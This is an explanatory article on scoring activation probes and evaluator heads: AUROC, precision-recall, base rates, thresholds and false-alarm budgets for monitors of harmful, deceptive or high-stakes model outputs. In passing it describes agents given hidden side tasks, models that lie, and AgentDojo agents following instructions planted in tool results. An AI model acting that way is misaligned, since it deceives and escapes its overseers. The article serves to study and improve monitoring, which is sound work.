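# Evaluation Metrics for Probes and Evaluator Heads: Accuracy, Calibration and the Correction of Systematic Errors

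## What are probes and evaluator heads, and what are they scored for?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and judges the text the model is processing, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is correct. An evaluator head is an output layer on a language model that returns a grade instead of text. Probes take little compute to run because they reuse activations the model has to compute anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes use about a million times less compute than a medium-sized language model doing the same monitoring. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings shaped the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini to catch misuse.

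How good a judgement is depends on what someone does with it. A developer who uses a probe to block requests has different needs from a researcher who wants to know how often models lie, so the same probe can serve one well and the other badly.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most probes read the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) define it in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to the chosen layer. In the models they studied, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, the vector has several thousand entries.

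A linear probe multiplies each entry x by a learned weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A sigmoid then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an activation had only three entries, (2, 1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.5, −1, 2) with b = −0.5. The total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the sigmoid turns that into 0.62. This number is the score the probe outputs for one item, before anyone has chosen a threshold for acting on it.

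The method is ordinary logistic regression, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a linear probe this way. To train one, a researcher collects activations for texts with known labels and adjusts w and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The language model stays fixed. Some researchers, such as Sadeghi and Becker, skip the sigmoid and use w·x directly. This doesn't affect how items are ranked, because the sigmoid preserves their order. A probe can rank items well even if a score of 0.62 does not correspond to a 62% chance that the label applies.

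A probe can score every token, but it usually has to give one verdict on the whole text, so some rule must pool the token scores. The simplest rules take the mean, the maximum or the score at the last token. Others take the highest average over a sliding window, or learn how much weight to give each token (an attention probe). The choice of rule can change the verdict. If 10 harmful tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score +5 each before the sigmoid, and the other 990 score −1, the mean is −0.94 and the prompt looks harmless, but the maximum is +5 and the prompt looks harmful.

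In the Gemini work, Kramár and colleagues trained linear probes on short prompts and tested them on attack requests placed inside very long ones. With mean pooling, the probe missed 99.13% of the attacks but raised false alarms on only 0.5% of long harmless prompts. When they instead took the maximum of a moving average over the token scores, misses fell to 1.73% and false alarms rose to 13.55%.

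No pooling rule is best in every setting. For detecting high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that reading only the last token consistently performed poorly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token beat the maximum in all six of their comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC (the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one). They had fitted the probe's direction on last tokens but applied it to every token, so part of the maximum's lower score may come from that mismatch. Still, the pooling rule is as much a part of a probe as its weights, and a reported result holds only for the two together.

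### Reward, value and correctness heads

The last layer of a language model turns the final activation into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these numbers to pick the next token. Replacing that layer with one that outputs a single number turns the network into a grader. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes this swap of output layers, or heads, on the same underlying network. The new layer can be as simple as a linear probe. The heads differ mostly in what developers train them to predict.

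At every token, a value head estimates the total reward to expect from that point on. Developers use value heads in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs, and train them to minimize the squared error between the estimate and the total reward that actually followed. If the head outputs 0.7 and the total reward is 1, the penalty is 0.09.

A reward head gives one number for a whole response. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where someone has marked which is better. Training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward for the preferred response and r_l the reward for the rejected one. If the preferred response gets 2.0 and the rejected one gets 0.5, the head implies an 82% chance that the preferred response is better, and the loss is 0.20. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses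 the head's output at the final token as the reward and leaves the outputs at all other tokens unused.

That formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the result. A reward of 2.0 therefore means very little on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating the raw number as an absolute utility.

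A correctness head outputs the probability that an answer is, or will be, right. An early example comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before they tried. The paper calls the component a "value head", although it predicts correctness, not future reward. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them against the known answer. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushes the head's output towards two thirds. The largest model's head reached an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen questions from the same trivia dataset, but its AUROC was only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a task of predicting missing words.

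In that experiment the researchers trained the whole model along with the head. The practical difference from a probe is that training a head may change the activations it reads. The distinction is less clear in recent work. *HARISSA* (2026) describes a system that uses probes to estimate whether an answer is correct, then uses the estimate to choose what size of model should handle a query. The model was fine-tuned to predict correctness before the probes were applied. When the probes were refitted on the model without that fine-tuning, the system's accuracy was 2.5 points lower on one set of medical questions and 5.5 points lower on another.

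### Where the labels come from

Scoring a probe or a head means comparing its output with a reference label, which is treated as the correct answer. If the label is wrong, a correct output counts as an error.

Some labels come from experts. Cybersecurity specialists curated and labelled the short attack prompts on which Kramár and colleagues tested their probes, along with harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The researchers still suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor results.

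Expert time is expensive, so many projects use an automatic grader. Some graders only compare strings, as with the trivia labels above, and may well mark a right answer wrong because of unexpected wording. More often the grader is another language model. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, discarded those with ratings from 4 to 7 or uncertain ratings, and labeled the rest high or low stakes. Human reviewers agreed with these labels 86.7% of the time. They agreed with each other only 77.6% of the time, and 58% of the time on a set of prompts that often required cultural background knowledge. A property like "high stakes" may have no single correct label. Discarding the middle of the scale also makes the test easier than real traffic, which includes ambiguous conversations.

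The label can also come from the instruction the researcher gave the model. If a prompt tells a model to lie, the reply is labelled deceptive. This takes little effort, but the model's behaviour may not match the instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues told AI agents to carry out a hidden side task alongside their official one. An agent's early steps can be honest work, so the researchers had a language model mark the step at which the side task began and counted the earlier steps as honest. For their separate training set of 163,016 transcripts, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They based that estimate on another language model's verdicts, so it would miss any mistake that the labels and those verdicts share.

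Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) are more pessimistic in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that the field does not yet have examples that people can confidently label deceptive or honest, which are needed to test a deception detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite these problems and avoid some of them by narrowing the target from deception to statements the model believes to be false. This makes the label's meaning clearer, but someone still has to establish what the model believes.

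### Ten thousand replies

To turn scores into decisions, a developer picks a threshold and flags every item that scores above it. Take 10,000 replies from a model, of which 400 have the property in question (say, they contain a lie), and suppose for now that the reference labels are right. At some threshold a probe produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 320 | 80 | 400 |
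| Does not have it | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Four ratios describe the table.

- The base rate is the share of all replies that have the property: 400 / 10,000 = 0.04.
- The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of replies with the property that the probe flags: 320 / 400 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of replies without the property that the probe flags: 480 / 9,600 = 0.05.
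- Precision is the share of flagged replies that really have the property: 320 / 800 = 0.40.

Most of the flags are false alarms even with an FPR of 5%, because there are 24 times as many actual negatives as actual positives. TPR and FPR each use only one row of the table, so changing the mix of replies does not affect them as long as the kinds of replies within each row stay the same. Precision uses both rows. It equals base rate × TPR / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR), so it changes with the base rate.

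This matters when reading published results because researchers often build test sets that are half positive, as McKenzie and colleagues did for all their evaluation sets. On 5,000 replies with the property and 5,000 without it, the probe above would catch 4,000 and raise 250 false alarms. Its precision would be 94%, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before.

### Four things to do with a score

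Some users only need a ranking. A reviewer with time to read 50 conversations wants the 50 most suspicious ones on top, whatever their exact scores. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks, but the result depends on which items are compared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. If the test compares answers across different questions, a probe can do well just by recognising hard questions. This doesn't help if the test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The shortcut can matter in practice. In *HARISSA*, a classifier that saw only the text of the question, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.74 at predicting correctness on one set of reasoning tasks.

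A probe used as an alarm needs a threshold, and only its errors at that threshold count. How much each kind of error matters depends on the setting. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, reasoning that attacks are rare and ordinary users should almost never trigger the system. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC of about 0.92 for a probe that catches only 43% of high-stakes conversations when allowed to flag 1% of the others. They conclude that it could not be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. As a first filter that passes cases to a monitor that needs more compute, it could be allowed many more false alarms and so catch many more high-stakes conversations.

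Other users treat the score itself as a probability and act on it. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe's output as the predicted rate at which a model will answer a question correctly, and decides from it when to step in with a further round of questions and answers. It evaluates the predictions by the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better), which ranged from 0.157 for the smallest model to 0.121 for the largest. This use depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order, since halving every score would preserve the ranking but make every stated probability half as large. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. McKenzie and colleagues found it imperfect in their probes, which underestimated the stakes relative to the labels on most of their datasets.

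The last use is to estimate how common a behaviour is, so only the total matters. In the table above, the probe flags 800 of 10,000 replies, so counting flags gives an estimate that 8% of replies contain a lie, when the true figure is 4%. Collecting a million replies would not help, because the estimate would still converge on 8%. The total is correct only when misses and false alarms are equal in number, and a probe can meet that condition while detecting lies poorly. For example, flagging 400 replies at random would give exactly 4% but catch, on average, only 16 of the 400 lies.

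Published deception rates are often counted this way, with a language model in place of the probe. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in software work, checked its automatic judge against human labels on 100 responses and found 94% agreement. The judge's deception rate on that sample would be exactly right if three of the six disagreements were misses and three were false alarms, but six percentage points off if all six were errors of the same kind.

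## What do accuracy, F1 and AUROC show, and what do they hide?

Of the 10,000 replies in the table, the probe catches 320 lies, misses 80, raises 480 false alarms and passes 9,120 honest replies. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label, which is (320 + 9,120) / 10,000 = 94.4%. A probe that never flags anything gets all 9,600 honest replies right and scores 96%, so accuracy ranks it above a probe that catches 80% of lies. This happens because accuracy counts every error equally, and the probe raises more false alarms than it catches lies. That ranking would be right if a missed lie were no worse than a false alarm, but most people who want a lie detector think it is worse.

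F1 ignores the 9,120 honest replies that the probe passed. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53

F1 depends on which class the researcher calls positive. A probe that never flags anything catches no lies, so its F1 is 0 when lies are the positive class. The same predictions give an F1 of 0.97 if honest replies are the positive class.

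This can make published scores hard to interpret. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes (ensembles of decision trees) to predict whether a program written by a language model would pass its tests, with correct programs as the positive class. On a benchmark of self-contained programming problems, probes that read the last token of the program reached an F1 of 0.958 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and 0.848 for Qwen3-Coder. About 88% of Nemotron's programs were correct, against 58% of Qwen's, so calling every program correct would give an F1 of about 0.93 for Nemotron and 0.74 for Qwen. Qwen's probe therefore improved more on that baseline, despite its lower F1. The two probes had nearly the same AUROC (0.891 for Nemotron and 0.903 for Qwen).

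Another of Klassert's probes, which read the first token of GPT-OSS-20B's response, had an F1 of 0.891. Calling every program correct would have scored slightly higher, at 0.896, although the probe's AUROC of 0.78 means that it ranked programs far better than chance. Klassert also compares the best F1 with another study's previous best of 0.83, while acknowledging that the tasks and models differ. Calling every Nemotron program correct would also have given an F1 above 0.83.

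### The same probe at three base rates

Suppose the model lies a tenth as often, in 40 of 10,000 replies, and the probe keeps its TPR of 80% and FPR of 5%. It now catches 32 lies and raises 498 false alarms, so its precision is 32 / 530, or about 6%. A reviewer has to read about 17 flagged replies to find one lie, up from 2.5. The table also includes a test set in which half the examples are positive, as researchers often use.

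| | 50% lies | 4% lies | 0.4% lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 50% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Precision | 94% | 40% | 6% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J, in the bottom rows, don't change because they use only TPR and FPR. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives that the probe flags and the share of negatives that it passes, here (0.80 + 0.95) / 2. Youden's J is TPR minus FPR. The two measures carry the same information, since balanced accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2. A probe that flags everything or nothing has a J of 0.

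Some papers report balanced accuracy under another name. For example, *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification* computes an "AUC" as (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, which is the area under an ROC curve drawn through a single threshold. This value can differ from the AUROC of the full ranking.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between verdict and label when both take the values 0 and 1. With TP, FP, TN and FN for true and false positives and negatives, the formula is

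MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC is 1 for a perfect probe and close to 0 for one that guesses. Unlike F1, it gives the same value whichever class the researcher calls positive. It still changes with the base rate, from 0.76 to 0.21 in the table. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the MCC as more robust to imbalance than many standard metrics but potentially unstable when imbalance is extreme.

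J doesn't depend on how common lies are, which makes it useful for judging whether a probe separates lies from honest replies. Staffing a review team, however, requires knowing the probe's precision at the base rate the team will face.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

All of these figures depend on one threshold. Lowering it flags more items, so TPR and FPR rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold, from the strictest, where the probe flags nothing, to the loosest, where it flags everything. Guessing gives a diagonal line. AUROC is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

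The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, with a tie counting as half a pair. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1. Each lie outscores two honest replies, so the lie scores higher in four of the six possible pairs and the AUROC is 0.67.

AUROC only compares positives with negatives, so it doesn't change when one class becomes rarer, provided the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) checked this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They drew 10,000 scores for classifiers of three skill levels, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50% of the items, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant across the three proportions.

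AUROC rises when the negatives become easier. If a researcher pads a test set with harmless prompts that no probe would mistake for an attack, every positive scores higher than all the new negatives, and the AUROC rises even though the probe is no better. Richardson and colleagues produced this effect with real antibody data by adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative.

### Two probes with an AUROC of 0.95

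A single area also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Take two imaginary probes:

- Probe A scores 90% of lies above every honest reply. The other 10% of lies are spread evenly among the honest replies, so each beats half of them on average. The AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.
- Probe B scores 10% of honest replies just like lies. The other 90% fall below every lie. A lie beats the first group half the time and the second group always, so the AUROC is again 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

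If each probe is allowed to flag 1% of honest replies, probe A catches about 90% of the lies. Probe B's threshold has to fall within the group where lies and honest replies look alike. Flagging 1% of all honest replies means flagging a tenth of the honest replies in that group, so the same threshold catches only a tenth of the lies. With 400 lies in 10,000 replies, both probes raise 96 false alarms, but A catches about 360 lies and B catches 40.

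If a developer can tolerate flagging 10% of honest replies, the order reverses, with Probe B catching every lie and Probe A catching 91%. B would work well as a first filter before a slower, more careful check, and A would work well as an alarm, but their AUROCs don't show this.

The gap matters most for monitors that look for rare and serious behaviour. A probe that scores one lie in ten above every honest statement, and scores the other lies at random, has an AUROC of 0.55. A probe that is slightly better than chance on every statement can have the same AUROC but is useless as an alarm. AI alignment researchers therefore have good reason to report the TPR at a small, stated FPR alongside the AUROC.

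### Precision-recall curves

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. The area under it is commonly computed as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values with the threshold set at each positive's score in turn. For the five replies above, the lie with a score of 0.9 ranks second, so precision at that threshold is 1/2. The other lie ranks third, so precision there is 2/3, and the area is 0.58.

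Random guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on a half-positive test set and 0.04 when 4% of replies are lies. Probes A and B, which AUROC doesn't distinguish, have areas of 0.91 and 0.29 at a base rate of 4%, and 0.97 and 0.91 on a half-positive test set. About 71% of B's flags would be false at the 4% base rate, but a reader who saw only its 0.91 from the half-positive set could easily expect few false flags.

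### Which area to use when positives are rare

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for precision-recall in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.8, one of which ranked more positives at the very top. Increasing the number of negatives from 1,000 to 10,000 left both ROC curves unchanged. But at one threshold of the weaker classifier, 500 true positives now came with 1,600 false positives instead of 160, so precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The precision-recall curve showed this drop and also distinguished the two classifiers.

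They then re-tested published tools for finding microRNA genes, using 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The tool with the highest AUROC (0.886) had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another tool had a lower AUROC (0.772) but the highest precision-recall area (0.106). Random guessing would give a precision-recall area of about 0.008.

Richardson and colleagues accept the arithmetic but argue that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate can compute precision from TPR and FPR. In one of their simulations, the same point on the ROC curve meant a precision of 0.87 when 10% of the items were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. They attribute the difference to the datasets, since the classifier had not changed. The base rate's effect on precision also makes areas under the precision-recall curve hard to compare between datasets. Subtracting the chance level or dividing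 by it didn't solve the problem, because the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. For users who care about the top of the ranking, they recommend the area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) go further in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* and reject the general claim that the precision-recall area is better when positives are rare. They write both areas as averages over the scores t of the positive items:

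AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items that score above t]

The difference between two probes on the same data therefore depends on the division in the second formula. Few items score above a high threshold, so each false positive there lowers precision much more. Suppose a probe ranks an honest reply immediately above a lie, in a dataset of 400 lies and 9,600 honest replies. Swapping the two raises AUROC by 1/3.84 million, wherever they are in the ranking. The swap raises the precision-recall area by 0.00125 if the replies were in first and second place. If they were in places 999 and 1,000, and the lie was the 300th lie from the top, the area rises by less than a thousandth as much.

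Whether mistakes among the highest-scored examples should count more depends on how the classifier will be used, and McDermott and colleagues argue that the rarity of positives alone doesn't settle it. They recommend AUROC when the use is not yet known, or when misses are the more serious error, as in a first screening for cancer. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

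The condition about groups comes from another of their results. When positives are much more common in one group than in another, correcting a ranking error in the group with more positives tends to raise the precision-recall area most. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of the first group and 1% of the second. The researchers repeatedly generated 15 random reshufflings of a model's ranking and kept the one with the best area. Selecting by precision-recall area improved the ranking of the first group and worsened that of the second, while selecting by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the effect grew as the base rates diverged. Similarly, if a developer picks among versions of a misuse probe by precision-recall area, the probe could tend to improve on topics where harmful requests are common and might get worse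 on topics where they are rare.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim they dispute. They found it in 424, of which 167 cited nothing for it and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The claim has persisted despite their criticism, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) again calls AUROC potentially misleading under severe imbalance, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve because it aims to catch as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false alarms among flagged cases under a limit. The precision-recall area instead reflects the best precision available at a given minimum recall.

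The objections to AUROC are strongest when someone uses it to predict how a probe will perform as an alarm. Switching to the precision-recall area doesn't fix this if the test set is half positive, because the area then applies to a setting where half of all texts are lies. TPR and FPR at the intended threshold are more useful, since a reader can combine them with any base rate. Adding very easy negatives to the test set barely changes the precision-recall area, which is its one practical advantage over AUROC. If a researcher doubled the number of honest replies in the example and all the new ones scored below every lie, Probe B's AUROC would rise from 0.95 to 0.975, while its precision-recall area would stay at 0.29.

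### How the choice of threshold changes accuracy and F1

Accuracy and F1 depend on a threshold, unlike AUROC, and the rule for choosing it can change both a lot. Suppose a stricter threshold on the probe from the 10,000-reply table catches 60% of lies with an FPR of 1%. J falls from 0.75 to 0.59, but F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.65. J gives a percentage point of TPR and of FPR equal weight, though here a point of FPR is 96 false alarms and a point of TPR is 4 lies. Two teams with identical probes could publish F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.65 because one chose its threshold to maximise J and the other to maximise F1.

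Picking the threshold on the test items adds a second distortion, because the chosen threshold will partly fit chance patterns in that sample. If a scorer outputs random numbers for 80 items, half of them positive, and a researcher picks the threshold with the highest J on those items, accuracy will average about 56%. With 400 items it will still average 53%. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the threshold on a separate set of items before looking at the test data.

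Both issues come up in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), which compares probes with other ways of detecting false answers. The comparison used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets of 400 items, about half of them positive. For accuracy and F1, the probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5, while the other methods used the threshold with the highest J.

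One of those other methods, exact-match self-consistency, samples five answers to a question and measures how many are the same string. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 throughout, which is chance level, but its F1 ranged from 0.010 to 0.678. On TruthfulQA, its F1 was 0.675 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.038 for Mistral-7B, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.502. Aiersilan attributes the instability to ties, because the method often gives every item the same score. A threshold just below the tied score flags everything, and one just above it flags almost nothing. J is about 0 either way, so the rule has no real basis for choosing between them, but F1 is about 0.67 with the lower threshold and close to 0 with the higher one. The highest F1, 0.678, is what flagging everything would score on a dataset that is 51.3% positive, the largest share in the study.

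The results for INSIDE, which measures how much a model's internal states vary between sampled answers, may show the second distortion. Its AUROC was between 0.433 and 0.529, sometimes worse than guessing, but its accuracy was above 50% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset and averaged 53.4%. Random scores would average about 53% if the threshold were chosen on the same 400 items used to measure accuracy. The similarity suggests that Aiersilan chose the thresholds this way, but doesn't prove it.

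If so, the different rules favoured the sampling methods, which performed worse. The probes had no such advantage, because their threshold was fixed, but they reached accuracies of at least 80%. Their AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were at least 0.904, compared with at most 0.541 for the sampling methods. The difference in inputs is a more serious imbalance, as Aiersilan acknowledges. The probes read the model's activations on the answer they had to judge, while the sampling methods were given only the question.

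Setting every method's threshold by the same rule removes at least the first distortion. *VAE-Inf* has each method flag a share of items equal to the share of positives in the dataset. On a credit card dataset with 0.17% fraud, each method flags the 0.17% of items it scores highest. Misses and false alarms are then equal in number, so precision, recall and F1 are equal too, and no method gains from a luckier threshold. The rule requires knowing the base rate, which a developer who monitors live traffic usually has to estimate.

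## How is a probe scored when only a few false alarms are affordable?

A team that monitors live traffic often knows how many false alarms it can handle before it knows how common the behaviour is. If there are 10,000 replies a day, nearly all harmless, and reviewers can read about 100 of the harmless ones, the team can tolerate an FPR of about 1%. The obvious way to score a probe is then to set the threshold at that FPR and report the share of lies it catches, which is its TPR at 1% FPR.

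In the example with 9,600 honest replies and 400 lies, a researcher would sort the honest replies by score and set the threshold at the 97th highest score, so that exactly 96 honest replies score above it. If 240 lies also score above it, the TPR at 1% FPR is 60%, compared with an expected 1% for random scores.

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve between an FPR of 0 and some limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average TPR over that range. If the TPR rises linearly from 40% at an FPR of 0 to 60% at an FPR of 1%, the area is 0.005 and the average TPR is 50%. The two imaginary probes that shared an AUROC of 0.95 have average TPRs of about 90% and 5% over the same range. This average is less sensitive than the TPR at a single threshold to the scores of a few honest replies, but it also includes thresholds stricter than the one the team will use. Some software rescales the area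 so that guessing gives 0.5, so a partial AUROC means little unless the paper states both the limit and the scale.

### Why the threshold needs its own data

Choosing the threshold on the test items can inflate accuracy, as the previous section showed. It also fixes the measured FPR at 1%, so the test can't show whether the FPR would stay at 1% on new data.

A researcher who fixes the threshold before testing can report both the TPR and the FPR on the test set. If the threshold was chosen for a 1% FPR and the test FPR is 4%, the team would face four times as many false alarms as planned. Reporting the TPR "at 1% FPR" from the test curve would hide this, because the threshold is then chosen to give 1% on the test set itself.

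### High-stakes conversations at 1% FPR

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. In 10,000 conversations of which 400 are high-stakes, the probe would catch 172 and the language model 220, with 96 false alarms each.

The choice of metric also changed which monitor looked better. The probes had a higher mean AUROC than Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller language model prompted to judge the stakes, but Llama-3.1-8B caught more high-stakes cases at 1% FPR. A developer who needed few false alarms and chose by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor.

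A 1% limit on false alarms is also hard to apply to a small test set. The smallest of the six in this study had 86 transcripts, 43 of them low-stakes. A single false alarm among those 43 would exceed the limit, so the threshold has to be higher than every low-stakes transcript's score, and one oddly worded transcript with a high score can determine the TPR.

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. They sent the language model the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. When half the test set is positive, the median is roughly where the two classes meet. In traffic with 4% positives, it would fall among ordinary conversations, so the language model would receive mostly those.

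Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by using two thresholds for the Gemini misuse probes. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, prompts that score above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges the rest. With about 8% of prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

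### One task, many chances for a false alarm

An FPR also depends on what the researcher counts. An AI agent working through a task may give the probe ten chances to raise an alarm, and a reviewer has to look at the task if any one of them does. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how quickly this adds up. If each row of data (one scored step or attempt) has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it stays quiet with probability 0.95. Ten independent rows all stay quiet with probability 0.95^10 = 0.599, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

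1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401, or 40.1%.

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% per row, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five independent rows and 64.2% over 20. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten independent rows requires an FPR of about 0.5% per row.

Rows from the same task are rarely independent. The FPR per task stays at 5% if the same tasks trigger an alarm on every row, but reaches 50% if no two alarms fall in the same task. The FPR per row is the same in both cases, so adding rows doesn't show which one applies, and the researcher has to group the data by task. One way is to give each harmless task the highest score of any of its rows and set the threshold on those maxima. Having several rows per task also helps detection, because the probe only has to flag one row of a harmful task.

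### How many negatives a threshold needs

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 5%. The strictest threshold the data can supply is the highest score among the harmless examples. Let s be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless traffic exceeds. If at least one harmless example scores above s, the highest score is a safe threshold. If none does, the highest score may be too low, and using it as the threshold may flag more than 5% of harmless traffic. Each harmless example has a 95% chance of scoring at or below s, so m independent examples all do so with probability 0.95^m.

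The developer therefore needs 0.95^m ≤ 0.05, which gives

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4

So at least 59 independent negatives are needed. A 10% limit needs 29, and a 1% limit needs 299. These numbers are enough to set a threshold with the stated confidence, but the probe may still catch nothing at that threshold.

More negatives allow a less strict threshold. Gao calculates that 100 are enough to use the second-highest score for a 5% limit, and 372 are enough to use the twelfth-highest. The expected FPR is still below the limit. A new harmless example is equally likely to fall into any of the m + 1 gaps between the sorted scores of m negatives, including the two ends, and r of those gaps lie above the r-th highest score. The expected FPR is therefore r / (m + 1), which is about 2% for the second-highest of 100. A developer who asks for a guaranteed 5% limit will miss some positives that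 a threshold with a 5% FPR would have caught.

The guarantee holds only if the negatives are independent and come from the same distribution as the traffic the probe will be used on. Because of the independence condition, ten attempts at one task count as one negative.

### Four alarms with locked thresholds

Gao applied this method in four settings, fixing thresholds for 5% and 10% limits before scoring the test data:

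- High-stakes inputs: the monitor judges whether a conversation from McKenzie and colleagues' data is high-stakes.
- Refusals: before Llama-3.2-3B starts its reply, the monitor predicts whether it will refuse the request.
- AgentDojo: an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B uses tools whose results contain planted instructions. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out.
- ST-WebAgentBench: an agent operates customer-management software through a browser, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

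Each setting compared an activation probe with a text-only monitor and with a joint monitor that combined the two. The text monitors used word patterns and, in all but the first setting, forecasts from a larger Qwen model. The table gives the FPR and TPR on the test data at the locked thresholds.

| Setting and monitor | Negatives used to set the threshold | AUROC | FPR / TPR, 5% limit | FPR / TPR, 10% limit |
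|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusals, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 100 | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activation | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

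Gao had required a TPR of at least 80% at both limits, and no monitor reached that at either one. The 80% threshold was specific to this project, and a monitor with a lower TPR might still be useful as a first filter.

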